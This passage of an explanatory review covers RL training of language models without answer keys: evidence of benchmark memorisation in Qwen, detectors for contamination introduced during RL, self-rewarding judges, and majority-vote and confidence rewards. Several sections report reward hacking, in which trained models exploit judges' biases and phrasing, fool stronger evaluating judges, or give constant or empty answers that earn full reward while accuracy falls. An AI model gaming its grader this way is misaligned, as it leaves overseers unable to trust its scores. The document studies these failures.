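| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
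| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 7.0% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 43.6% | 24.8% | 15.0% | 7.4% |

On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got four answers right whether it saw the whole question or less than half of it, which is hard to explain unless it had memorized some of the problems. On AIME 2025, it got five right with whole questions but only one with 80% of the text, so it can also solve some contest problems it hasn't seen.

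The Fudan team reports that Qwen scored 53.6% on MATH-500 when shown only 60% of each question's text, while the base version of Llama scored 2.4%. This comparison is not very informative, because base Llama scored only 1.6% on whole questions in the same setup. Llama's instruct model is a fairer comparison, and it kept about a third of its whole-question score when shown 60% of the text, while Qwen kept about three-quarters.

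Adding the chat template cut Qwen's score on the 60% fragments from 53.6% to 20.2%. This 33-point drop is larger than its 22-point drop on whole questions, as expected if the template hides memorized answers. But the template also presents the fragment as a finished message, which makes the model less likely to complete it.

A low completion rate doesn't prove that a model never saw the questions. The extended version of the paper includes Alibaba's newer Qwen3 models, whose base versions completed 21.8% (4B), 32.0% (8B) and 43.6% (14B) of MATH-500 questions when given the first 60% of each. The assistant versions, which Alibaba made by training those models further, had the same pre-training but completed 5.2%, 5.8% and 7.4%, almost as low as Llama.

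The test also doesn't show that memory caused the gains from training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* comes closer by running the test before and after training with spurious rewards. On the MATH-500 questions that changed from wrong to right, the model completed more fragments and got more answers right than before training. Some of the rise in right answers is expected, because the researchers picked questions the trained model could answer. But picking questions the same way on LiveMathBench produced no clear rise.

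### Arithmetic no model has seen

The Fudan team considered whether contamination or Qwen's strong mathematical ability explained the gains from random rewards. They reasoned that if ability were the cause, random rewards should also work on problems the model could not have seen, so they built a benchmark of such problems called RandomCalculation.

Its building blocks are the whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To make an expression with i operations, a program takes a random expression with j operations and another with i − 1 − j, then joins them by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. There are 1,000 problems for each length from one to 20 steps. A five-step example is:

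45² − (94/6) ÷ ((76/4) ÷ (19/5) − 35³) + 81² = 8586.00036544592

Models almost never match all those decimals, so a reward of 1 or 0 would give them very little to learn from. The team used a graded reward instead. If the model's answer is a and the right answer is b:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + 0.000001), 1)

The first penalty depends on the absolute error and the second on the relative error. In the example above, an answer of 8586 scores 0.9998. An answer of 8500 is about 1% off and scores 0.495, and an answer of 0 scores 0.

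The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on five-step and ten-step problems. Each time they used 700 problems for training and kept 300 for testing. The average reward on the test problems changed as follows:

- Correct rewards: it rose steadily.
- Random rewards: two runs were unstable, with small gains at best.
- Incorrect majority-vote labels: the model stayed near its starting level or improved slightly and unreliably.
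- Inverted rewards (1 minus the correct reward): performance quickly collapsed.

With correct rewards, Qwen's average score rose above its best-of-16 score from before training, which counts only the best of 16 attempts at each problem. Training therefore did more than make the model reliably produce the best answer it could already find in 16 tries, although it might have found better ones with more tries. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved with correct rewards but never reached its own best-of-16 score, and spurious rewards pushed it below its starting score.

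The Fudan team concludes that these results rule out mathematical ability as the explanation and point to contamination. That is too strong, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in the skills it tests as well as in whether the model has seen the questions. It tests long calculations with awkward decimals, and Qwen gets worse at them as the number of steps grows. If random rewards bring out existing skill, we would expect little improvement on a task the model does badly. Writing Python without running it also helps little when the answer has ten decimal places.

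The experiment suggests that difficulty matters. Spurious rewards produced small gains on five-step problems, which the team attributes to learning the answer format, but the gains faded on ten-step problems. Both sets of problems are equally new to the model, so contamination can't explain the difference.

By contrast, Mao and colleagues found that random rewards could greatly improve OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic problems once the model had entered mid-training. A better test of the contamination explanation would use new problems that match MATH-500 in style and difficulty. LiveMathBench is closer in style, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves only 7% of its problems.

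### Similar answers before and after training

The Fudan team also compared what Qwen wrote before and after training, using ROUGE-L to measure the overlap. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and equals 1 for identical texts. On MATH-500, the overlap was 0.56 with correct rewards and 0.60 with random ones. On RandomCalculation, it was between 0.19 and 0.28 for every reward tested. The model's next-word probabilities changed less on MATH-500 than on RandomCalculation.

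The researchers think the model was recalling the same memorized solutions before and after training. They say they find this more likely than the idea that training brought out code reasoning.

But the low overlap on arithmetic may have a simpler cause. In a long calculation, one different intermediate result changes all the numbers after it, even if the method stays the same. The comparison also involves models trained on different problems. Shao and colleagues found that the share of answers with code rose from 65% to almost 96% under random rewards, so many responses to MATH-500 did change.

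### Looking for the memory inside the model

For *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, presented at ICML in 2026, researchers looked for signs of recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They began with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the tokens)

If the model gives every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. A lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model.

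The researchers measured perplexity on MATH-500 before training and after 50, 100 and 150 steps with incorrect rewards. The perplexity of the correct answers fell, meaning the model predicted them better, but the perplexity of the full text rose because the model predicted the questions worse. The researchers call this the "Perplexity Paradox" and interpret it as a sign that the model takes a shortcut from the question to a memorized answer.

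In Llama and OLMo, full-text perplexity and answer perplexity both rose. The rise in full-text perplexity is therefore not specific to Qwen and may just be a side effect of training on bad rewards. The fall in Qwen's answer perplexity is better evidence of recall, because it occurred on the older tests but not on LiveMathBench.

#### Layers 18 to 20

The model passes text through 28 layers. Each has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which many researchers regard as the main store of facts. To find out which layers mattered, the researchers copied internal values from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the improvement carried over. Copying MLP values carried over more of the improvement than copying attention values. It worked well up to layers 18 to 20, but much less well from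 layer 21 on.

The researchers call layers 18 to 20 the "Functional Anchor" and think these layers trigger the recall. They call the layers from 21 onward "Structural Adapters" and think these adjust the model's internal state so that the recalled answer can reach the output. In Llama, copying values recovered little of the improvement at any layer.

A model can memorize an answer and still fail to give it. For example, a model sampled twice on a MATH-500 question gave the correct answer, 4, in one response and 3 in the other. In the correct response, an early signal appeared at layer 19, and the MLP at layer 23 then strongly favoured "4". In the incorrect response, the signal at layer 19 was weaker, though the MLPs at layers 23 to 25 still favoured "4".

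#### Removing, weakening and strengthening the effect

The researchers next returned some layers of the trained model to their original weights. They tested this on questions they labelled as leaked, meaning that the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards:

| Version of the model | MATH-500 "leaked" questions | MinervaMath "leaked" questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
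| MLPs in layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| MLPs in layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Untrained | 78% | 50% |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500. Accuracy hardly changed on questions the model had always answered correctly. On LiveMathBench questions selected in the same way, accuracy stayed at 70%.

In the last row of the table, the untrained model gets 78% of the questions right, even though the researchers chose these questions because it got them wrong. The two evaluations presumably used different prompts or sampling. If so, the model could already answer many of the "leaked" questions under other conditions, whether from memory or by solving them.

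A model's answer to a question can also change from wrong to right because of better formatting or reasoning, so the change alone doesn't show that the question leaked. For example, the researchers treat MinervaMath as contaminated, but in the partial-question test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of the benchmark's 272 questions when given the first 60% of each.

They also changed the strength of ten selected neurons in a layer while the model was answering. At layer 18, weakening them lowered accuracy on the contaminated tests by 3.8 points and strengthening them raised it by 4.4. However, the selection favoured neurons linked to the words of the correct answer, and strengthening such neurons could help even without a memorized solution. The same procedure had no consistent effect on LiveMathBench, which counts against that explanation.

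A more selective version used a detector at layer 19 to decide when to halve the activity of 50 neurons. Of 128 MATH-500 questions whose answers had changed from wrong to right, 79 triggered the detector, and 19 of the 128 answers became wrong again. No question from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench triggered it. This links about 15% of the new right answers to the suspected shortcut. The true share may be higher because the intervention only weakened the neurons.

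#### Qwen3 and LiveMathBench

The evidence of recall in Qwen3-8B is mixed. The model could complete MATH-500 questions from fragments, and its score rose a lot after training with incorrect rewards. Some of its internal changes resembled those in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although the largest came at layer 33. But training improved its completions much less, and copying internal values between models gave a pattern more like Llama's. If Qwen3-8B improved this much with only weak signs of recall, something else probably contributed.

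Spurious rewards also slightly raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on LiveMathBench, the researchers' clean test. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The researchers suggest that it had learned to present its solutions better and to use abilities it already had. This explanation is reasonable, but it could also apply to MATH-500, where the model had much more to gain from better presentation.

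### Gains without leaked questions

The logic puzzles in *Mirage or Method?* are the strongest evidence that contamination doesn't fully explain the gains. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B partial questions from the Operation section of KOR-Bench, and neither model completed any of them, even when given 80% of the text. Yet training with random rewards raised Qwen's score on these puzzles by 26.4 points and the Llama instruct model's by 8.8.

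The models also failed to complete any questions from the Puzzle section of the same benchmark. Random rewards raised Qwen's Puzzle score by only 0.4 points and lowered Llama's by 1.2. Both sections appear equally clean, so contamination can't explain why random rewards helped on Operation but not on Puzzle. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' existing skill at Operation.

However, the gains on Operation may not reflect better reasoning. Rewarding format alone raised Llama's score by 8.4 points, almost as much as random rewards did. For Qwen, format accounted for 10.0 of the 26.4 points gained. Llama may mostly have learned to present its answers better, while Qwen seems to have changed in other ways too.

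The gains that Chen and colleagues saw in other models are weaker evidence, because they come mainly from MATH-500.

The memory explanation also fits poorly with Shao and colleagues' base-six question, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B got the original wrong and the versions with changed numbers right. A model that had only memorized the answer should have done the opposite. This is only one question, though, and Qwen may have been trained on MATH problems with altered numbers, as Lambert suggested. It could then have learned a method for a whole type of test question without memorizing any particular answer. A partial-question test would probably not detect this kind of exposure.

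Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the random-reward gains unresolved, partly because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. More than one explanation could also be true. Qwen's pre-training data clearly included many MATH-500 questions, but nobody has measured how much of its 21-point gain from random rewards came from memorization.

### Test questions in the reinforcement learning data

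Test questions can also get into reinforcement learning data. TTRL trains on them deliberately, without the answers, but other teams can include them by accident when they combine public problem sets.

Contamination is harder to detect when it happens during reinforcement learning than during pre-training. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the text it sees, so unusually low perplexity on a passage can be a sign that the model has seen it before. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers and never trains it to predict the wording of the question, so it has less effect on the question's perplexity.

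Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, looked for a different trace. They noticed that after reinforcement learning, a model tends to settle on one way of solving the problems that earned it rewards. Their method, Self-Critique, tests this in three steps:

1. The model answers the question with greedy decoding.
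2. It sees its own answer and tries to solve the question in a different way.
3. A program compares how uncertain the model was at each token of the two answers. It lowers the similarity score if their lengths differ.

High similarity suggests that the model couldn't leave its usual path, which makes the question suspect.

To test the method, Tao and colleagues added half of the AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 questions to a large set of training problems. They also used two kinds of computer-generated logic puzzles, Knights & Knaves and SAT, with the existing training puzzles as the contaminated set and newly generated ones as the clean set. They then tested how well each detector separated contaminated questions from clean ones. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen contaminated question higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Recall, the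 best of the older detectors, measures how the probability of a text changes when unrelated text comes before it.

| Model and detector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Knights & Knaves | SAT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Self-Critique | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Recall | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, Self-Critique | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
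| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, Recall | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

The other older detectors averaged between 0.42 and 0.53. Self-Critique is clearly better, but an AUC of 0.70 still means it ranks about three pairs in ten the wrong way round. It can raise suspicion about a set of questions but can't reliably show that a model trained on a particular one. The AIME figures are also uncertain because each comes from only 15 contaminated questions and 15 clean ones. An AUC of 0.72 from so few questions has a standard error of about 0.09.

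The method does not need the model's full list of next-token probabilities. With only the three most likely tokens at each step, its AUC on AIME 2025 fell slightly, from 0.716 to 0.702. Outsiders could therefore use it on some models whose weights they can't download.

A newer detector uses the model's internal layers instead of its output. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) found in *LaRA* that contamination from reinforcement learning alters these layers in recognizable ways, such as making them more sensitive to small changes. Their detector outperformed existing output-based detectors, but it needs access to the model's internal values.

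Contamination at this stage may not always raise scores much. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that adding test questions to the reinforcement learning data made no significant difference in short training runs.

If a model saw a question in pre-training, later training on that question can also be harder to detect. Tao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on half the test questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems that many researchers believe leaked into pre-training data. Self-Critique was much better at detecting which questions they had used when they considered only questions with few signs of earlier exposure. A random selection of the same size brought no improvement. The method would probably struggle with Qwen on MATH-500, since the model had already seen many of those questions in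 pre-training.

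## Models that grade their own answers

Training a model without an answer key still requires a way to grade its responses. A language model can read and score each response, or the training can reward the answers the model gives most often or most confidently. Both kinds of grade can rise, even on a test the model has never seen, without the model getting more questions right.

### The self-rewarding loop

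Researchers call a language model that grades responses an LLM judge. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, as both writer and judge. They argued that a fixed grader can't improve along with the model it trains. Each round had four steps:

1. The model writes several responses to an instruction.
2. The same model scores each response, following a grading prompt.
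3. A program pairs high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones.
4. Training makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns directly from such pairs.

After three rounds, the model outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard where another language model picks the better of two responses. Yuan and colleagues reported that the model had also become better at judging responses.

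But the loop trains the model mostly to write answers rather than to grade them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, warns that if the judge stops improving, its feedback becomes less useful and the model writing the answers learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. A later method, Meta-Rewarding, also trains the judge by having the model grade its own grading, but this still adds no outside information. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing methods did poorly on mathematics, where a response can read well and still be wrong.

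### Lenient judges

The grading prompt can be lenient. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces the five-point scale used in self-rewarding. A response earns the first point for being relevant, even if incomplete, the second for addressing a substantial part of the question, and the third for answering the basic elements in a useful way. None of these three points explicitly requires the answer to be correct.

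Judges also make mistakes when they only have to assess correctness. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500 in which an LLM checker passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. One reward model (a model trained to score responses) erred the other way, passing only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of right ones.

If the error rates stay constant, a judge's mistakes make a real improvement look smaller. With the first checker's error rates:

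judged score = 0.838 × share right + 0.336 × share wrong

- 50% of answers right: judged score 58.7%
- 70% of answers right: judged score 68.7%

With this judge, a real gain of 20 points shows up as 10. The judge overstates a model's accuracy only when fewer than about 67% of the model's answers are right. The bigger danger is that training may change which wrong answers the model gives. Suppose the model still gets 50% right, but its wrong answers become more convincing and the judge now passes 60% of them. The judged score then rises 13 points, from 58.7% to 71.9%.

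Gupta and Joshi report a training experiment on medical questions in which a judge gave credit for each item on a rubric, a list of things a good response should contain. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited items that didn't deserve credit grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge, but other judges who compared responses without the rubric still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The rubric evidently rewarded the wrong things, and a more accurate judge can't fix that.

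In another experiment in the survey, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In extreme cases, models end up giving empty answers that their judge accepts.

### Preferences for style and length

A judge can also reward the way a response is written. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) lists a preference for models similar to the judge as one of the known biases. In a self-rewarding loop, the same model writes and grades the responses, so this bias could affect every grade. Training then makes the responses more typical of the model, and the grades rise again.

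*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a mathematical version of the loop in which the grade is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own response. The model therefore gives its highest grades to the responses it was most likely to write. A real judge reads the response and follows instructions, so this version shows self-preference in isolation and does not measure how strong it usually is.

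Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers used GRPO to train a model against a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. Rephrasing shouldn't change the mathematics, so a large part of the gain probably came from wording that the reward model scored highly.

Length is even easier to exploit, because a model can write more without knowing more. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* measured how much damage length-based grading errors can do. Its authors compared the weight update from each reward with the update from correct rewards, using a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and negative values mean partly opposite. They tested these rewards on responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

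| Reward | Agreement with the correct update |
|---|---|
| Correct rewards, 20% flipped at random | 1.01 |
| Correct rewards, 20% flipped by a rule based on length | 0.29 |
| Correct rewards, 31% flipped by a rule based on length | −0.13 |
| Length alone | −0.42 |
| An existing reward model | 0.98 |

(The value just above 1 is sampling error.) Random mistakes cancel out over many questions, but mistakes that follow the same rule on every question add up. The length rules are artificial, and the real reward model did almost as well as correct rewards. But that last measurement was taken before training, so the model couldn't yet have learned to exploit the reward model's preferences.

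Training can quickly lead a model to exploit a judge's biases. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and training exploited six of them within 68 to 478 steps. Biases less related to the task took longer to find.

Using several judges helps less than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 result that nine leading models, used together as judges, carry only about as much information as two independent votes. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, a standard formula gives:

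effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For nine judges to be worth two independent votes, the correlation between their errors (ρ) would have to be about 0.44. Better ways of combining the nine judgments closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. So strong recent models still share many of their mistakes, although this result doesn't show how many come from self-preference or answer length.

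### One judge for training and testing

If the same judge assigns rewards during training and scores the final test, the test can't reveal the judge's mistakes. When the judge rewards certain kinds of wrong answer, the model learns to give more of them. The judge then accepts those answers on the test for the same reason, so the test score rises along with the reward.

Evaluating a model with a second judge is only a partial safeguard. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained models against one judge and evaluated them with a stronger one. Models trained against ordinary judges learned to exploit them, regardless of the judges' size. Judges that reason before scoring seemed harder to exploit, but models trained against them produced responses that also fooled the stronger judge, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test.

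The original self-rewarding result was tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, which used a different judge from the one in training. That judge was still a language model, though, and may have favored some of the same kinds of answers. A test with an independent grader would be more convincing.

### Grading by majority vote

Math answers can be graded without a judge, since a program can compare final answers directly. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had a model write 64 responses to each test question and used the most common answer as the label. They trained the model with GRPO on 32 of those responses, giving a reward of 1 to each that matched the label. They repeated the vote whenever the question came up again, so the label could change as the model changed.

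Suppose the right answer to a question is 204 and the model writes 16 responses:

| Final answer | Responses | Reward from the vote | Reward from an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 204 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Eleven other answers | 1 each | 0 | 0 |

The vote picks 70, which is wrong, but 11 of the 16 rewards are still correct. The 11 scattered answers are also wrong, so they get no reward, just as they would with the answer key. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

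It explains an odd result from AIME 2024. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training, only 37% of the voted labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. All rewards are right when the label is right, so about 87% must have been right when it was wrong:

0.37 × 100% + 0.63 × 87% ≈ 92%

This is possible because the model's wrong answers were so varied. Its most common answer made up only 16.6% of responses on average.

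The 92% is only about five percentage points better than giving every response a reward of zero. The untrained model solved about 13% of these problems per attempt, so all-zero rewards would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. GRPO also gives rare rewards a lot of weight. In the example above, each response of 70 gets an advantage of +2.08, while every other response, including the two correct ones, gets −0.48. Although most of the rewards are right, the update makes the wrong answer, 70, more likely and the correct answer, 204, less likely.

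### From 12.9% to 40.2%

TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%, or from about 4 to about 12 of the 30 questions. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, but its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved on AIME 2024, from 4.6% to 10.0%, though later reruns on other model families often showed no gain.

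The starting score of 46.7% is one of the low ones for this model, which scores about 70% on MATH-500 without its chat template. The results for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B suggest what may have been wrong. Zuo and colleagues trained it separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500:

| Level | Before | After | Tokens per response, before | Tokens per response, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
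| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 71.2% | 2,339 | 624 |
| 2 | 33.0% | 76.2% | 2,125 | 614 |
| 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% | 2,121 | 672 |
| 4 | 32.5% | 58.7% | 1,775 | 784 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 39.2% | 1,751 | 985 |

Before training, the model did worse on the easiest problems than on the second-hardest ones, which is hard to explain by mathematical ability. It also wrote its longest responses to the easiest problems, and the test capped responses at 3,072 tokens. After training, its responses to those problems were about a quarter as long. Much of the gain could have come from the model learning to stop once it had an answer.

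Zuo and colleagues have a good argument that TTRL does more than make the model repeat its usual answer. If it did only that, a single response after training could at best match the untrained model's majority vote. But on AMC, the trained 1.5B model's average score beat the untrained model's 16-response vote by more than 20 points. Something the model learned on one problem must have helped with others. What it learned need not have been mathematics, because learning to finish its answers would also help on every problem, and unfinished responses weaken the untrained model's vote too.

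### Rewards for confidence

Voting only works when a program can tell whether two answers match. Confidence rewards avoid this by using the probabilities the model gave to tokens while writing. He and colleagues compared several of them. For a response of T tokens, where pₜ is the probability of the token the model wrote at step t and Hₜ is the entropy of its choice there:

- Token entropy: reward = −(1/T) Σ Hₜ, which is highest when the model has little doubt at each step.
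- Trajectory entropy: reward = (1/T) Σ log pₜ, which is highest when the model wrote the tokens it thought most likely.
- Probability: reward = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T, the probability of the whole response.
- Self-certainty: the distance from a uniform spread that Intuitor uses.

None of these formulas contains the right answer. They can only help if the model tends to be more confident when it is right.

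He and colleagues explain why such rewards strengthen whatever the model already favours, using majority voting as the main example. Let p be the probability of the majority answer and β the penalty for moving away from the current model. The best possible update changes p to:

new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

If β is 1 and the majority answer starts with a probability of 40%, repeated updates raise it to 64%, 83% and then 93%, whether the answer is right or wrong. Real training steps move only part of the way to these values, but the researchers prove that the model ends up always giving its initial majority answer, provided that it remains the majority answer and each step makes it more likely. They sketch a similar argument for most confidence rewards, in which likely responses get higher rewards and so become even more likely.

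They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with the trajectory-entropy reward. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its original answer, whether it was right or wrong. On the other three, the answer changed between right and wrong, and not always for the better.

The rewards fail in different ways as training continues. The probability reward leads to very short responses, because each added token multiplies the response's probability by a number below 1. The entropy rewards lead to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority voting get worse more slowly.

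### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

He et al. then trained the same model on about 17,000 problems. At first, training with majority-vote rewards matched or beat training with an answer key on three competition tests. Later, the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The team tuned the settings for five rewards, but nearly all the runs eventually got worse. With the most stable settings they could find, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of the voting runs, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 in about 260 steps.

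*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 to two unrelated problems. In one, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. All its responses agreed, so it earned the full reward. The model could still work out the correct answer, but it had learned to give the same answer everywhere, which guarantees agreement.

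*From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem in Qwen2.5-7B trained on AIME 2024. Agreement between the model's responses rose much faster when the reward came from voting among them than when it came from correct labels, but accuracy didn't rise to match. A rising voting reward is therefore poor evidence of improvement.

Researchers have tried to prevent collapse by adding a small bonus for rare answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) found that a fixed bonus works if it is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, but fails if it is added afterward. The order probably matters because the standard deviation shrinks as the model's answers converge. When 31 of 32 responses agree, the standard deviation is 0.17, so dividing by it makes the voting reward almost six times as large. The bonus grows by the same factor only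 if it is added before the division.

Such fixes preserve a wider range of answers but don't identify the correct one. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about safeguards for voting in general, noting that the reward still depends on the model's own distribution of answers.

### Problems lost and problems learned

An average score can also hide losses on individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed each problem through TTRL training. Across three models and two tests, they classed 21.6% of problems as degraded and only 0.7% as learned, although average scores held steady or rose.

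They describe a short period early in training when the right answer still wins some votes. A popular wrong answer then starts to win more often, each win makes it more likely to win again, and the right answer almost disappears. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) likewise treats voting as a race between the leading answers to each question.

The pooled figures hide big differences between models. These are the MATH-500 results:

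| Model | Degraded | Learned | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% | 89.1% |

Llama accounted for almost four-fifths of the degraded problems. Qwen3-4B had hardly any, and its average rose by 36 points even though Lin and colleagues counted only 0.4% of problems as learned.

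That mismatch comes partly from the definitions. A problem counts as degraded if the model started at 50% or higher on it and fell by more than 20 points. It counts as learned only if the model started below 15% and reached at least 50%. A problem that rose from 20% to 90% is classed as "marginal stable". The starting figure is also an average over the first three checkpoints, so it can include early gains. The ratio of 31 degraded problems to one learned therefore doesn't compare harm and benefit fairly.

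It is also unclear whether Llama's average accuracy held. Accuracy on its degraded problems fell by 63 points on average. Even if every problem ended training with the highest accuracy its category allows, overall accuracy would be only about 45%, below the 52.1% in the table. The reported score may come from an earlier checkpoint. If so, the damage would have been visible in the final checkpoint's average.

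### How wrong votes can still help

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* makes the strongest defence of majority voting. It argues that looking at one question at a time is misleading because each training step combines many questions. In the experiments, a question's own label caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, and the other questions in the batch caused the rest.

Correct rewards tend to push the weights in a shared direction, while the errors from wrong votes push them in unrelated directions. If each of 256 questions contributes a push of size 1, the total is 256 when the pushes share a direction, but only about 16 when their directions are unrelated. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

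The researchers also tested the model on 134 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, nearly all of them absent from the training data. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those, or 19.7%, about three times as many as chance differences between samples would produce. Only 4.4% of the majority answers that had been right became wrong.

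Most of the improvement was in consistency, though. On the whole of MATH-500, the gain shrank as the researchers let the model vote over more responses:

| Training reward | Gain with one response | Gain with a 64-response vote |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 23.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Answer key | 26.2 points | 9.9 points |

Voting looks almost as good as an answer key with one response, but with 64 it produces about a quarter of the answer key's gain. The training runs were short and used only a Qwen model, and Qwen models can improve even with random rewards. The errors built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would, which might matter in a longer run. If a model makes the same mistake on many questions, as with a common misconception, the errors no longer cancel.

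Another advantage of voting is that training can stay stable on small sets of problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Training on the 40 problems of a single AMC test also stayed stable and raised scores on both that test and AIME 2024. The researchers think a small set changes the model only locally. GRPO could also contribute, since its updates stop once all the answers to a question agree, which happens sooner with fewer questions.

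In a more extreme test, He et al. chose 32 problems on which almost every initial vote was wrong, and the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. Wrong votes therefore don't always do harm, but correct votes can't explain the gain. It looks more like the gains from incorrect labels in the spurious-reward experiments.

### A little outside checking

A model's own grades are more useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. In a study by He and colleagues, a model solved Countdown puzzles, which require combining given numbers to reach a target, and then checked whether its solutions hit the target. Around training step 200, its grades became less accurate as it began to exploit its own checking, but they recovered and its true score kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the same model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base model was much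 more sensitive to the wording of the checking prompt.

Outside checks can help even when they cover few answers or are often wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check solutions before the vote, because otherwise a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the votes each round. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25% to 39% of the answers the tool approved were correct. Giving approved answers extra weight still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. Discarding every answer the tool rejected made results worse, probably because it was wrong so often.

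Another method in the survey accepts a majority answer only if the proof checker Lean can confirm it. A model trained this way averaged 35.40% across nine tests, compared with 35.56% for one trained with an answer key. A third method uses correct labels for 20% of the training problems. Training didn't collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but it did when they chose the same number at random.

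## Models that write their own training data

A model can also write the text used for its own next weight update. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) calls this text a self-edit and the method SEAL. The main experiment compares several arms, which are versions of the same model trained on different material. Subtracting one arm's score from another's shows roughly how much each change in material added, which a single before-and-after comparison can't show.

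### The two loops

The inner loop handles one passage of text at a time:

1. The model reads the passage and writes notes on it, as a list of implications.
2. Training software fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the notes.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

The outer loop used the copy's scores to improve the note-writing. In each of two rounds, the model wrote five sets of notes for each of 50 passages. The researchers tested every set with three random seeds, which took 750 small training runs and about six hours on two GPUs. They then fine-tuned the original model on the best set for each passage.

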